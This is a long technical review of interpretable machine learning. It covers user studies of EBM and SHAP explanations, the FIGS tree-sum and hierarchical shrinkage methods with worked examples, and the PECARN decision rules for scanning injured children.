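In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used an EBM with its built-in graphs, and five used a black box with SHAP. The team, which included developers of the EBM, had built six common problems into the exercise.

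| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| A false age of 38 for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two separate inputs | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used for present-day predictions | 10 of 11 |
| Too few errors shown to work out how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

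The team counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem. Participants still noticed only about 2.5 of the six problems on average, while rating their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. Nearly everyone noticed one problem, which came up when they were asked directly whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work. The false ages made predicted income spike at 38. One EBM user said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

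The team then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. EBM users read the graphs more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less taxing. For some participants, the researchers scrambled the graphs' labels so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. This lowered people's confidence in the model, and EBM users became more sceptical than SHAP users. This favours the EBM, but the two tools also draw different graphs, so the advantage may come partly from the graphs' design.

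Yet scrambling the labels did not significantly reduce people's willingness to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated it ready. Fewer than 6% could correctly explain the score on any of the graphs, which is in log odds for an EBM.

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) followed this with a controlled experiment on 119 practitioners, using the same income data. A comparison group with no ready-made graphs answered 59% of the questions correctly. People with EBM graphs answered 44% correctly, and people with SHAP graphs 42%. People with interactive dashboards, one built on each method, did no better, at 41% and 42%. Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so someone guessing at random would have been right 40% of the time on average.

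The comparison group also took about 20 minutes over the questions, while the others took 3 to 5. Kaur and colleagues conclude that the tools encouraged people to settle for the first plausible answer. However, the comparison group had optional hints with code for some of the same information. In effect, the experiment compared displays that people had to seek out with displays that they were given, and the extra effort may explain much of the difference.

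### Decisions with and without a view of the model

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals. Participants could use an additive model with an average error of about 80 bikes, and about half of them saw its curves. Among those who had to decide in advance whether to rely on the model, 63.9% of the people who had seen the curves chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who hadn't. Across all participants, the average error was 108.8 bikes with the curves and 115.9 without. Either difference could be due to chance, and detecting an effect this small would have taken about 1,300 people.

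Letting people adjust the model's prediction by up to 50 bikes had a larger effect. The share who chose the model's prediction rose from 51.1% to 73.9%, and their group's average error fell from 128.3 to 109.5.

Written explanations from a language model do not seem to improve decisions either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person had a high income. All of them saw predictions by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people who saw them followed both correct and incorrect predictions more often. Marusich and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people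 found a written version of SHAP's output more convincing than the output alone in 93% of cases. In the 320-person study, though, GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions, so the result may not apply to a written summary of a transparent model.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The reviewers saw a model's risk score, either alone or with one of eight versions of SHAP. No version made the reviewers more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Some of the scores came from logistic regression, whose weights a person could have read directly. The explanations consisted only of SHAP charts and short reasons based on them, so the experiment did not test whether reading the model itself would have helped.

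### Clinicians

Results from medicine are more favourable. The 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 34 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' decisions. Diagnosis improved in 23 of them and did not change significantly in four. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments.

Many of the studies compared clinicians' accuracy before and after they received AI assistance, which can mix the benefit of the prediction with the benefit of the explanation. In one study, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with assistance that included explanations, but the predictions alone might have produced the same gain.

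*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026) tested three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate: feature attributions, rules, and examples of what would change the prediction. All three increased clinicians' trust in the model and understanding of it. But more trust is useful only if it is warranted, and the fraud reviewers became more confident without becoming more accurate. Both medical sources also concern explanations of black boxes, so neither shows how doctors would do with a model they could read in full.

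### First encounters and long practice

Most participants in these experiments were new to the model. Bohlen's participants finished in about 20 minutes and looked at the curves before making any predictions. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) gave people eight loan requests for practice and eight more for the test. *ReShap* (2026) asked 50 people to work out, four times each, what a decision tree would do in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The stakes were also low. Bohlen's participants could earn a bonus of up to £5, whereas a doctor who trusts the wrong rule may miss an injury.

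Because the researchers assigned people to displays at random, the larger experiments give good evidence of how a display affects newcomers, but much weaker evidence of how it affects an emergency doctor who has applied the same four-line rule hundreds of times and no longer needs to look at it.

General experience with machine learning is a poor substitute for practice with a particular model, and its effects were inconsistent. In the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues, more experienced people read the graphs more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. In the 2024 experiment, experience did not stop people from settling for plausible answers. None of these experiments followed doctors, loan officers or analysts through months of work with a transparent model.

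In a pilot for the apartment experiments, people who had used the two-input model on earlier apartments began to give estimates close to its predictions before seeing them. They had apparently learned that the model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. This hints that repeated use of a small model may teach people to reproduce its judgments without it, including its mistakes.

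## Small sums of trees and hierarchical shrinkage (2022)

In the apartment experiments, people predicted a model's output best when it had only two inputs. If a tree has to be small for people to follow it, it can have only a few splits, and CART often wastes them. In early 2022, a group around the statistician Bin Yu at the University of California, Berkeley, posted two remedies. FIGS (Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums) spreads the splits over several small trees and adds up their outputs. Hierarchical shrinkage keeps a tree's splits and corrects the predictions at its leaves.

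### Why one tree needs so many splits

Tan and colleagues illustrate the waste with a function of three inputs:

$$y = \mathbb{1}[X_1 > 0] + \mathbb{1}[X_2 > 0]\cdot\mathbb{1}[X_3 > 0]$$

Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in its brackets is true and 0 otherwise. So $y$ increases by 1 if $X_1$ is positive and by another 1 if $X_2$ and $X_3$ are both positive.

Two trees can express this with three splits. One tree splits on $X_1$, and the other splits on $X_2$ and then, where $X_2$ is positive, on $X_3$. A single tree needs at least five, whichever input it splits on first. If it starts with $X_1$, for example, it has to test $X_2$ and $X_3$ on both sides of that split, because the second point is available whether or not the first one is.

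Risk factors can behave the same way. If a seat belt mark adds the same amount to a child's risk whatever the coma score, a single tree has to repeat the coma-score split in both branches of the seat-belt split.

With more components, the repetition multiplies. To reproduce a sum of $K$ trees that use unrelated inputs, a single tree $f$ generally needs

$$\#\text{leaves}(f) \ge \prod_{k=1}^{K} \#\text{leaves}(f_k)$$

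A single tree equivalent to a sum of ten one-split trees has at least 1,024 leaves, too many for anyone to read. It would probably also predict badly, because each leaf would contain few cases, which makes its average unreliable, and because a deep tree is more likely to split on an input unrelated to the outcome.

### Growing several trees at once

FIGS begins with no trees and adds one split at a time:

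1. Calculate each case's residual, which is its outcome minus the sum of the current trees' outputs.
2. In every leaf of every existing tree, find the split that most reduces the impurity of the residuals, using CART's formula.
3. Find the best split for a new tree, which would start with all the cases.
4. Make only the best of all these splits. Each new leaf gets its parent's value plus the average residual of its cases, and a new tree's root has the value zero.
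5. Repeat until the total number of splits reaches the limit.

We can try this on the three-input function with eight cases, one for each combination of positive and negative inputs. The table shows the impurity decrease for the best candidates.

| Step | Best split in an existing tree | Best split for a new tree | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $X_1$: 2.00 | Start a tree with $X_1$ |
| 2 | $X_2$, below either side of $X_1$: 0.25 | $X_2$: 0.50 | Start a second tree with $X_2$ |
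| 3 | $X_3$, where $X_2$ is positive: 1.00 | $X_3$: 0.50 | Extend the second tree |

At step 2, $X_3$ would do as well as $X_2$, and choosing it would lead to an equivalent model. After step 3 every residual is zero. CART makes the same first split, but it cannot start a second tree, so it needs four more splits.

The first tree now outputs 0.25 or 1.25. The second outputs 0.75 if $X_2$ and $X_3$ are both positive and −0.25 otherwise. The totals are correct, although each tree's output differs by 0.25 from the component it represents. A reader should therefore compare a tree's leaves with each other rather than treat any one leaf as a prediction.

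The sum of trees leaves less to print and learn. Working out a single case takes two or three tests with either model, plus an addition for the sum of trees.

### Run time, stopping and related methods

For $n$ cases, $d$ inputs and $m$ splits, the worst-case run time of FIGS grows in proportion to $dm^2n^2$, compared with $dmn^2$ for CART. FIGS has the extra factor of $m$ because each new split changes the residuals of cases in all the trees, so it must search every leaf again, while CART searches only the two leaves it has just made. The extra time matters little for a model that stops at 15 splits.

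The analyst sets the limit on splits using cross-validation (repeatedly fitting the model to some of the data and testing it on the rest) and by considering how much the intended users can read. Tan and colleagues note that cross-validation alone tends to select larger models. FIGS can also stop when no available split reduces the impurity by more than a chosen amount.

Boosting also fits trees to residuals, but it finishes each tree before starting the next, whereas FIGS can extend any of its trees at any step. Its trees are described as growing "in competition with one another" (Singh, Tan and Yu, *FIGS*, 2022). Each tree in a random forest has to represent the whole function, so it repeats subtrees, as CART does.

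RuleFit, an older method, is closer to FIGS. It grows many trees, extracts rules from them and fits a linear model that gives each rule a weight. The analyst sets the depth of the trees in advance, which limits how many conditions a rule can combine. FIGS adds another condition to a branch only when that is the most useful split available.

### What the theory proves

Suppose that the true relationship is a sum of separate components,

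$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x_{I_k})$$

where each $I_k$ is a block of inputs, no input belongs to two blocks, and the blocks are statistically independent of one another. Tan and colleagues prove that, in the limit of unlimited data, every tree FIGS grows uses inputs from only one block. They call this disentanglement.

The core of the proof is a comparison between two places to put the same split. Suppose an existing tree has so far split only on inputs from block 1, and the next candidate is an input from block 2. Because the blocks are independent, the split helps the cases in one leaf of that tree exactly as much, on average, as it helps everyone else. Its total benefit in the leaf is therefore

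$$\Delta_{\text{leaf}} = \pi(t)\,\Delta_{\text{new tree}}$$

where $\pi(t)$ is the share of the population that reaches leaf $t$. That share is below 1, so the new tree always wins. In the eight-case example, each side of $X_1$ contained half the cases, and the split on $X_2$ was worth 0.25 there and 0.50 in a new tree.

Real inputs are rarely independent, and finite samples can make the wrong split look better. The theorem also allows FIGS to spread one component over several trees. Tan and colleagues warn against assuming that separate trees correspond to separate causes.

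A second theorem shows that when each of $d$ inputs makes its own smooth contribution, the squared error of a suitable sum of trees can fall at a rate of $dn^{-2/3}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Earlier work had shown that a single tree's error cannot fall faster than $n^{-2/(d+2)}$ in this setting. With ten inputs, halving the error at these rates takes about 2.8 times as much data for the sum and 64 times as much for the single tree. More generally, if inputs interact only within $K$ separate blocks, the rate for the sum is $Kn^{-2/(d_{\max}+2)}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the number of inputs in the largest block. If all the inputs interact in one block, the advantage disappears.

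This faster rate holds only under oracle conditions. The proof assumes that someone who already knows the blocks has supplied the structure of every tree, so only the leaf values must be learned from the data. It also excludes the increasingly rare cases in which a new point lands in a leaf with hardly any data. FIGS has to find the structure itself, one greedy split at a time, and no theorem guarantees that it will find a good one.

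Simulations give some support for the algorithm itself. Tan and colleagues generated data with 50 inputs from four known functions, using between 100 and 2,500 training cases. One function was a plain sum of 20 inputs, and the others involved interactions among three or eight inputs at a time. Additive models did best on the plain sum but poorly on the interactions. Random forests and XGBoost had the opposite problem. FIGS was best or close to best on all four at moderate sample sizes.

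### FIGS on real data

Tan and colleagues published FIGS in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2025, three years after the first version appeared. They tested it on six classification datasets, with 768 to 101,763 cases, and nine datasets in which the outcome is a quantity, such as a house price. They compared FIGS with CART, RuleFit and boosted one-split trees at the same number of splits, and added a random forest of 100 trees as a black-box reference.

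FIGS was the best of the transparent methods on average when models had very few splits, and its lead was larger on bigger datasets. FIGS needed fewer than 15 splits to beat the random forest on two of these bigger datasets, one of 30,000 credit-card customers, some of whom defaulted, and the other of 6,172 people at risk of reoffending.

The random forest may have been a fairly weak baseline. Forests usually let each tree grow until its leaves are pure, and the Berkeley group found in its work on shrinkage that forests trained on the same recidivism records improved when they were corrected for overfitting. Short CORELS rule lists had already matched random forests at predicting reoffending. Still, it is useful for a court or lender to know that a forest of a hundred trees can predict no better than a model with 15 splits.

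The smallest classification dataset covered 768 women, 268 of whom developed diabetes. FIGS did very well on it with fewer than ten splits, but as it added more it began to overfit, and its predictions for new cases got worse. In one pair of models fitted to these data, FIGS was easier to read than CART but practically no more accurate, with an AUC only 0.003 higher. It used fewer inputs and splits, and none of its trees combined two inputs, so a reader could see at once that each risk factor acted separately.

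Tan and colleagues measured interpretability by the number of splits and did not test how well people could read the resulting models. To get a prediction from a FIGS model, a user has to follow a path through every tree and add the outputs, while a single tree requires only one path. The experiments with readers do not directly show which is easier to read when both are the same size.

For problems where accuracy matters more than readability, Tan and colleagues also developed Bagging-FIGS. It fits 100 FIGS models to random samples of the cases, allows each split to use only a random subset of the inputs, and averages the predictions. With all methods at their default settings, its average AUC was 0.015 higher than XGBoost's and 0.013 higher than a random forest's. But a person can't read an average of 100 models, whereas an ordinary additive model did about as well and has curves a person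 can inspect.

Singh, Tan and Yu promise "XGBoost-level performance with the interpretability and speed of CART" in the title of their article. But in the paper's comparison without a limit on splits, the model that matched XGBoost was Bagging-FIGS, not the single FIGS model that people can read.

### Less favourable comparisons

In *RO-FIGS*, Matjašec, Simidjievski and Jamnik (2025) tested FIGS on 22 classification datasets, including the same diabetes data, and tuned each method's settings. They ranked 11 methods by balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), with 11 as the best rank.

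| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| RO-FIGS | 8.8 |
| CatBoost, a boosting program | 8.5 |
| Random forest | 6.1 |
| Single decision tree | 5.3 |
| FIGS | 4.5 |
| Optimal tree, at most three levels deep | 3.4 |

In the test by Matjašec and colleagues, FIGS ranked below an ordinary tree, the model it was meant to improve on, but the test compared a FIGS model of readable size with trees that could be much larger. They limited FIGS to 20 splits and penalised its size more directly than that of the single trees, which they penalised only for depth. A tree ten levels deep can have hundreds of splits. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, compared models of equal size.

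Ranks also don't show how close many of the results were. FIGS beat the random forest on at least five of the 22 datasets and was within three percentage points of it on at least nine others. Its large losses came on a few problems with complicated interactions. One of these was to tell from the final board whether a player had won at tic-tac-toe. A model has to check eight lines of three squares, which is hard to do with 20 splits, and FIGS scored 84.3% on this problem while the forest scored 95.9%.

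Matjašec and colleagues blame the strict limit on splits, and their own version stops only when further splits bring too little improvement. It also allows oblique splits, which test a weighted sum of several inputs. On the diabetes data it needed just one split, on a combination of glucose, age and body-mass index, and scored 73.6% against 70.2% for FIGS. Counting splits makes such a model look simpler than it is, because a doctor cannot check a weighted sum at a glance as they can check whether glucose is above a threshold.

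FIGS also competes with methods that start with a black box. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) selects a small set of rules from a large ensemble and reports that these rule sets consistently beat FIGS on four datasets, at sizes from 5 to 30 rules. It attributes this to FIGS having to arrange its rules into trees, which makes them easier to draw but restricts which rules can go together. The developers of the new method ran this comparison themselves, as Tan and colleagues had run theirs.

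A more thorough search can also improve accuracy. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* speeds up the search for the best single tree by solving only some subproblems exactly. A tree found this way still has to duplicate subtrees when the data are additive. FIGS avoids this duplication but is greedy, and Tan and colleagues suggest future work on searching for the best sum of trees.

Tan and colleagues also developed G-FIGS, which fits a separate model for each group of patients, such as infants and older children, while borrowing information from the other groups. *Weighted Sum-of-Trees Model for Clustered Data* (McCoy, Tomczak and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to predict outcomes for groups missing from the training data. It grows one tree per known group and weights each tree's prediction by how closely the new case resembles that group. In simulations this beat a single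 tree and approached a random forest when the groups differed strongly. But some of those models contained 32 trees, which makes them much larger than the models FIGS was designed to produce.

### Correcting the leaves

A decision tree's predictions can be much too confident when a leaf contains few training examples. If a leaf contains four children and all were injured, CART predicts a 100% risk of injury for the next child who reaches it. The usual remedy is pruning, which removes the leaf. *Hierarchical Shrinkage* (Agarwal, Tan and colleagues, 2022) keeps the leaf and moves its prediction toward the averages of the larger groups above it in the tree.

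A case travels from the root $t_0$ through a series of smaller groups to its leaf $t_L$. CART's prediction is the root's average plus all the changes in the average along the way. Hierarchical shrinkage reduces each change:

$$\hat f_\lambda(x) = \bar y_{t_0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\bar y_{t_l} - \bar y_{t_{l-1}}}{1 + \lambda / N(t_{l-1})}$$

Here $\bar y_t$ is the average outcome in group $t$, $N(t)$ is its number of cases, and the penalty $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Each denominator uses the count for the group being split, so changes from splitting a large group shrink very little, while those from splitting a small one shrink a lot.

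Suppose 20 of 100 children were injured. Among 20 of them with a seat belt mark, 10 were injured, and four of those 20 also had a low coma score and were all injured. With a penalty of 10, the calculation for the last group is:

| Group | Cases | Average | Change | Divide by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 100 | 0.2 | | | 0.20 |
| Seat belt mark | 20 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 1 + 10/100 = 1.1 | +0.27 |
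| Low coma score as well | 4 | 1.0 | +0.5 | 1 + 10/20 = 1.5 | +0.33 |

The contributions add up to about 0.81, so the predicted risk falls from 100% to 81%. A penalty of zero would leave the tree unchanged, and a very large one would give every child a predicted risk of 20%, the overall average.

A simpler correction, which XGBoost uses, is leaf-based shrinkage. It ignores the groups in between and pulls the leaf straight toward the overall average, by an amount that depends only on the leaf's own size:

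$$0.2 + \frac{1.0 - 0.2}{1 + 10/4} \approx 0.43$$

The resulting risk of 43% is below the 50% observed among all children with a seat belt mark, even though every child in this leaf was injured. Leaf-based shrinkage discards the evidence from the other 16 children with the mark, which hierarchical shrinkage uses.

The correction takes very little computing because it needs only the averages and counts stored in the finished tree. Agarwal and colleagues call it "post-hoc" for this reason, but it changes the model's predictions rather than explaining them. The tree keeps the same splits, so it is as easy to follow as before, but its predictions are harder to check. A reader can verify "four out of four" from the leaf's cases alone, whereas 81% also depends on the penalty and on every group above the leaf.

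### Why it is ridge regression

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Agarwal and colleagues prove that hierarchical shrinkage is exactly this, with one input for each split in the tree. For a split of group $t$ into a left part $t_L$ and a right part $t_R$, the input is

$$\psi_t(x) = \frac{N(t_R)\,\mathbb{1}[x \in t_L] - N(t_L)\,\mathbb{1}[x \in t_R]}{\sqrt{N(t_L)\,N(t_R)}}$$

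It is positive for cases that go left, negative for those that go right, and zero for those that never reach the split. An ordinary linear regression on these inputs, after subtracting the overall average from the outcomes, reproduces the tree's predictions. Ridge regression instead chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\sum_t \beta_t\, \psi_t(x_i) - y_i\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_t \beta_t^2$$

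In general, changing one weight in a regression affects the best values of the others. These inputs are orthogonal, which means that the product of any two sums to zero over the training cases, so each weight can be solved separately. The squares of $\psi_t$ add up to $N(t)$, and the solution is

$$\hat\beta_{\lambda,t} = \frac{\sum_i \psi_t(x_i)\,y_i}{N(t) + \lambda} = \frac{\hat\beta_t}{1 + \lambda/N(t)}$$

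where $\hat\beta_t$ is the weight without a penalty. The denominator is the one in the shrinkage formula.

Leaf-based shrinkage is also ridge regression, but with one input per leaf, which may explain why it does worse. The ideal penalty for a single weight is roughly the noise in the outcomes divided by the square of the true weight, so larger true weights need less shrinkage. A leaf's weight reflects how far its risk is from the average, and this can vary widely between leaves, so one shared penalty will be too strong for some leaves and too weak for others.

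A split's weight reflects the difference between its two sides. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the square of this difference falls with depth roughly as $2^{-2\,\text{depth}/p}$, where $p$ is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, the squared difference only halves over five levels, so one penalty suits most splits reasonably well. The argument for a single penalty is much weaker with two inputs, because the squared difference falls to a thirty-second over the same depth.

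This part of the argument is heuristic, unlike the ridge equivalence. It assumes that splits divide groups fairly evenly, that noise is similar throughout the tree, and that the tree's structure does not depend on the outcomes used to fit its predictions. CART violates the last assumption because it uses those same outcomes to choose splits. The main argument for hierarchical shrinkage is therefore how well it performs.

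### Gains in accuracy and steadier attributions

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on eight classification datasets and eight with numerical outcomes, ranging from 200 to 20,640 cases. They chose the penalty by cross-validation and averaged results over ten random divisions of the data. For numerical outcomes they used $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcomes that a model accounts for. The average relative improvements for trees with 15 leaves were:

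| Tree | Gain in AUC | Gain in $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CART | 6.2% | 9.8% |
| CART with pruning | 6.5% | 10.1% |
| C4.5, another greedy method | 8% | |

These gains are relative, so a 6.2% gain would raise an AUC of 0.70 to about 0.74. AUC depends only on how cases rank, and shrinkage can improve it because it moves tiny leaves with extreme averages more than large ones, which changes their order. Shrinkage also improved pruned trees, which shows that pruning does not make the same correction. Hierarchical shrinkage never reduced accuracy on these datasets and tended to outperform leaf-based shrinkage.

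Shrinkage helped most with small datasets and trees with many leaves, where CART overfits most. A tree with 15 leaves may be too big for a dataset with 270 cases, so using fewer leaves might have given part of the improvement. In a simulation with 500 training cases, CART's error on new cases first fell and then rose as the tree grew, while the error with shrinkage stayed low. Choosing too large a tree therefore does less harm with shrinkage. Agarwal and colleagues point out that shrinkage can lead cross-validation to select a larger tree, which could reveal small groups of unusual cases but also gives people more to read.

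Trees from other fitting methods needed less correction. Shrinkage left optimal trees as accurate as before or slightly more accurate. It made almost no difference to BART, which adds up many small trees and already restrains their predictions.

Random forests benefited more from shrinkage. Applying it to every tree improved the forests' accuracy and worked better than tuning their depth or the number of inputs considered at each split, on all but one dataset. A forest with shrinkage often needed only a fifth as many trees to match an ordinary one. On the diabetes data, shrinkage raised the AUC of a forest that used two inputs from 0.733 to 0.787 and made the boundary between its high-risk and low-risk regions much smoother.

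Shrinkage also made the forests' SHAP attributions more stable, even on datasets where it hardly changed accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by refitting forests to 100 random selections of the training data and measuring how much the attributions for the same held-out cases varied. This stability helps people who use SHAP to explain decisions, because an explanation that depends on which patients happened to be in the sample is of little use.

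Part of this stability, however, follows from how SHAP is calculated. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, and shrinkage makes that difference smaller. With an enormous penalty, every attribution would be zero, which is perfectly stable but explains nothing. The improvement in accuracy on other datasets is better evidence that shrinkage removes noise and not only signal.

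### Later versions of shrinkage

Agarwal and colleagues presented hierarchical shrinkage at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022, and the imodels package includes it. Later methods change either how the correction works or when it happens.

*Bayesian post-hoc regularization of random forests* (2023) replaces the fixed formula with a Beta distribution for the likely share of positive cases, which it updates with the counts in each group from the root to the leaf. On four small datasets, its AUC was similar to that of hierarchical shrinkage, and its balanced accuracy was usually better. AUC depends on how cases are ranked and balanced accuracy depends on a cut-off, so the new version seems mainly to have moved predictions across the cut-off without ranking cases much better. Pfeifer and Gevaert wrote the code, building on imodels, and a later version of the paper appeared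 in *Information Sciences* as *Tree smoothing*.

Both versions begin after the tree is complete, so neither can undo a bad split. *STAND* (2024) applies hierarchical shrinkage earlier, to the proportions used to calculate impurity and choose each split. It is meant for systems that learn a task from a handful of examples. Deep in such a tree, a group may contain only two or three cases, which an input can separate perfectly by chance. Shrinking the group's proportions toward those of the larger groups above it makes a chance separation less likely to decide the split.

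*ShrinkageTrees* (2026), a software package for Bayesian tree ensembles, uses a general level of shrinkage for each tree and a separate scale for every leaf instead of a single penalty, so leaves with strong signals can be shrunk very little. This is more flexible than hierarchical shrinkage, but it requires estimating many more quantities, and an analyst can no longer calculate the shrinkage from a tree's printed counts and one penalty.

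Both Berkeley papers suggest combining shrinkage with FIGS, but the mathematics does not carry over exactly. The inputs for different splits are orthogonal within one tree but generally not across FIGS trees, because the same cases pass through every tree. Shrinking each tree separately would therefore differ from ridge regression on the whole sum, which would have to adjust all the trees' weights together.

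## Decision rules for injured children (2009–2026)

Before anyone applied FIGS to medicine, emergency doctors had short rules for deciding which injured children to scan. More than 600,000 children a year come to American emergency departments with a possible abdominal injury, and more than 650,000 with a possible brain injury. *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children* (Ugalde, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors scan about a quarter of the children with possible abdominal injuries and half of those with possible brain injuries, and that around nine in ten of these scans show no injury. An abdominal scan carries a lifetime cancer risk of up to 1 in 485, and a head scan up to 1 in 960.

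A rule that spares children a scan has to catch almost every injury that needs treatment, but it doesn't have to be perfect. If doctors scanned 10,000 children who each had a 0.1% risk of such an injury, the scans would find about ten injuries and might cause about 20 cancers. The two harms are hard to compare, since internal bleeding can kill within hours and a cancer may take decades to appear. Still, at a risk this low, scanning everyone could easily do more harm than good.

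### How PECARN built its rules

The PECARN network published its two rules for head injuries in 2009, using records of 42,412 children. *Predictive modeling in pediatric traumatic brain injury using machine learning* reports that doctors had given 35.3% of these children CT scans. One of the rules is for children too young to report symptoms such as headache.

| Under 2 years | 2 years and over |
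|---|---|
| Reduced alertness or confusion | Reduced alertness or confusion |
| Unconscious for 5 seconds or more | Unconscious for any time |
| Swelling on the scalp, except the forehead | Severe headache |
| A skull fracture the doctor can feel, or may be missing under swelling | Signs of a fracture at the base of the skull |
| Odd behaviour, according to a parent | Vomiting |
| Severe accident, such as a fall of over 3 feet | Severe accident, such as a fall of over 5 feet |

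A child with none of the six signs is at very low risk and can usually go without a scan. The rules predict "clinically important" brain injuries, meaning those that lead to death, brain surgery, more than 24 hours on a breathing tube, or at least two nights in hospital with an injury visible on the scan. They may class a child with a small bleed that needs no treatment as very low risk, and this doesn't count as a miss.

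PECARN set aside 8,627 of the children for testing, and *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury* reports the results. The rule for children under two identified all 25 important injuries and cleared 53.7% of the children without one. The rule for older children identified 61 of 63 and cleared 58.2% of those without one.

The abdominal rule followed in 2013. It came from 12,044 children whom 20 emergency departments had seen between 2007 and 2010. Of these, 203 had an injury that needed treatment, such as surgery or a blood transfusion, or that killed them. The developers discarded any sign that was missing for more than 5% of children, and any that two doctors examining the same child disagreed about too often. They then used CART to build a rule list from the rest. It has seven signs:

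- an injury to the abdominal wall, such as a seat belt mark
- a coma score below 14
- a tender abdomen
- an injury to the chest wall
- abdominal pain
- weak or absent breath sounds
- vomiting

If a child has none of them, the doctor can skip the scan. The rule needs no blood test or ultrasound, so any doctor can apply it at the bedside. It caught 197 of the 203 children and cleared 42.5% of the rest. Physician's Weekly reports that 23% of the abdominal scans in the study, or roughly 1,200, went to children the rule would have cleared.

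These results were probably optimistic, because they came from the same children used to develop the rule. HealthDay's *Prediction rule can obviate abdominal CT scans in children* quotes the developers' warning that the findings "require external validation before implementation."

### The 2022 stability test

Validating a rule on new patients takes years. Kornblith, Singh, Yu and colleagues looked for a faster check that could identify a weak rule before that validation, and tried it on the abdominal rule.

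They followed the PCS framework (predictability, computability and stability), which Yu and Kumbier set out in 2020. Predictability means that a model works on data not used to fit it. Computability means that other people can repeat the analysis with reasonable resources, and here fitting all the models took less than ten minutes on a laptop. Stability means that results change little when analysts make different but reasonable choices, such as treating the coma score as a number or splitting it at 14. Analysts repeat the work under these alternatives and put less trust in any result that changes.

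Kornblith and colleagues split the children in the PECARN records into 7,985 for fitting and 4,059 for testing. They compared the published rule, a CART tree, a CART rule list, RuleFit, a Bayesian rule list and an iterative random forest. The Bayesian rule list favours short lists unless the data support longer ones. The iterative random forest refits a forest several times, with more weight on the inputs that proved useful. The table shows sensitivity and specificity when the analysts gave sensitivity five times the weight of specificity.

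| Rule | Fitting data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Published PECARN rule | 98% / 43% | 94% / 41% |
| RuleFit | 95% / 47% | 97% / 33% |
| Bayesian rule list | 89% / 59% | 90% / 58% |
| CART rule list | 94% / 29% | 91% / 28% |
| CART tree | 95% / 58% | 84% / 56% |
| Iterative random forest | 98% / 70% | 71% / 68% |

The forest was clearly the best rule on the fitting data but the worst on the test data, where it missed about 20 of the 70 children who needed treatment.

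Small gaps in the table mean little because, with 70 cases, the difference between 97% and 94% is two children. The published rule also had an advantage, since its developers had used data from all 12,044 children, including those in the new test set. The forest's poor performance is weak evidence about black boxes in general, because Kornblith and colleagues limited every model to fewer than ten steps.

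The next test used 2,188 children from 14 trauma centres outside PECARN. The published rule identified 60 of the 62 who needed treatment, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 44%. The methods ranked in the same order as on the PECARN test data, so that easier check had correctly indicated their relative performance. The outside records were weaker evidence than a new study would have been, because the centres had not enrolled every eligible child and had followed patients up only through medical records.

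Kornblith and colleagues counted how often each sign appeared across the different rules to see which signs were stable. They also shuffled each sign's values among the patients and measured how much a rule's errors increased. The three signs in the four-line belly rule (abdominal wall, coma score and tenderness) stood out on both measures. In the outside data, checking only these three signs identified the same 60 children as checking all seven.

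In the original PECARN data, the shorter rule, which drops the other four signs, missed 11 more children than the full rule. At that rate, about three of the 62 outside cases should have had only one of these weaker signs, so the fact that none did may be partly luck. The benefit of a shorter rule is also unclear. Kornblith and colleagues give both versions a specificity of 44% in the outside data, yet they write that the four extra signs lower specificity substantially. Removing signs can only increase the number of children a rule clears, so 44% is probably the full rule's specificity.

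### Sharing data between babies and older children

Fitting separate rules for babies, as PECARN did for head injuries, leaves much less data to learn from, because there are far fewer babies than older children. The abdominal data include 1,167 children under two. If they needed treatment at the same rate as the older children, only about 20 of them did.

Nasseri, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Group Probability-Weighted Tree Sums for Interpretable Modeling of Heterogeneous Data*, described how G-FIGS, the variant of FIGS for separate groups of patients, shares the data. To build the model for babies, it works in two steps:

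1. Fit a classifier, such as logistic regression, that estimates how likely each child is to be under two, judging only by the signs and the accident. Age itself is left out, because it would make every probability 0 or 1 and the groups would share nothing.
2. Fit FIGS to all the children, giving each one a weight equal to that probability.

The impurity of a group $t$ then becomes

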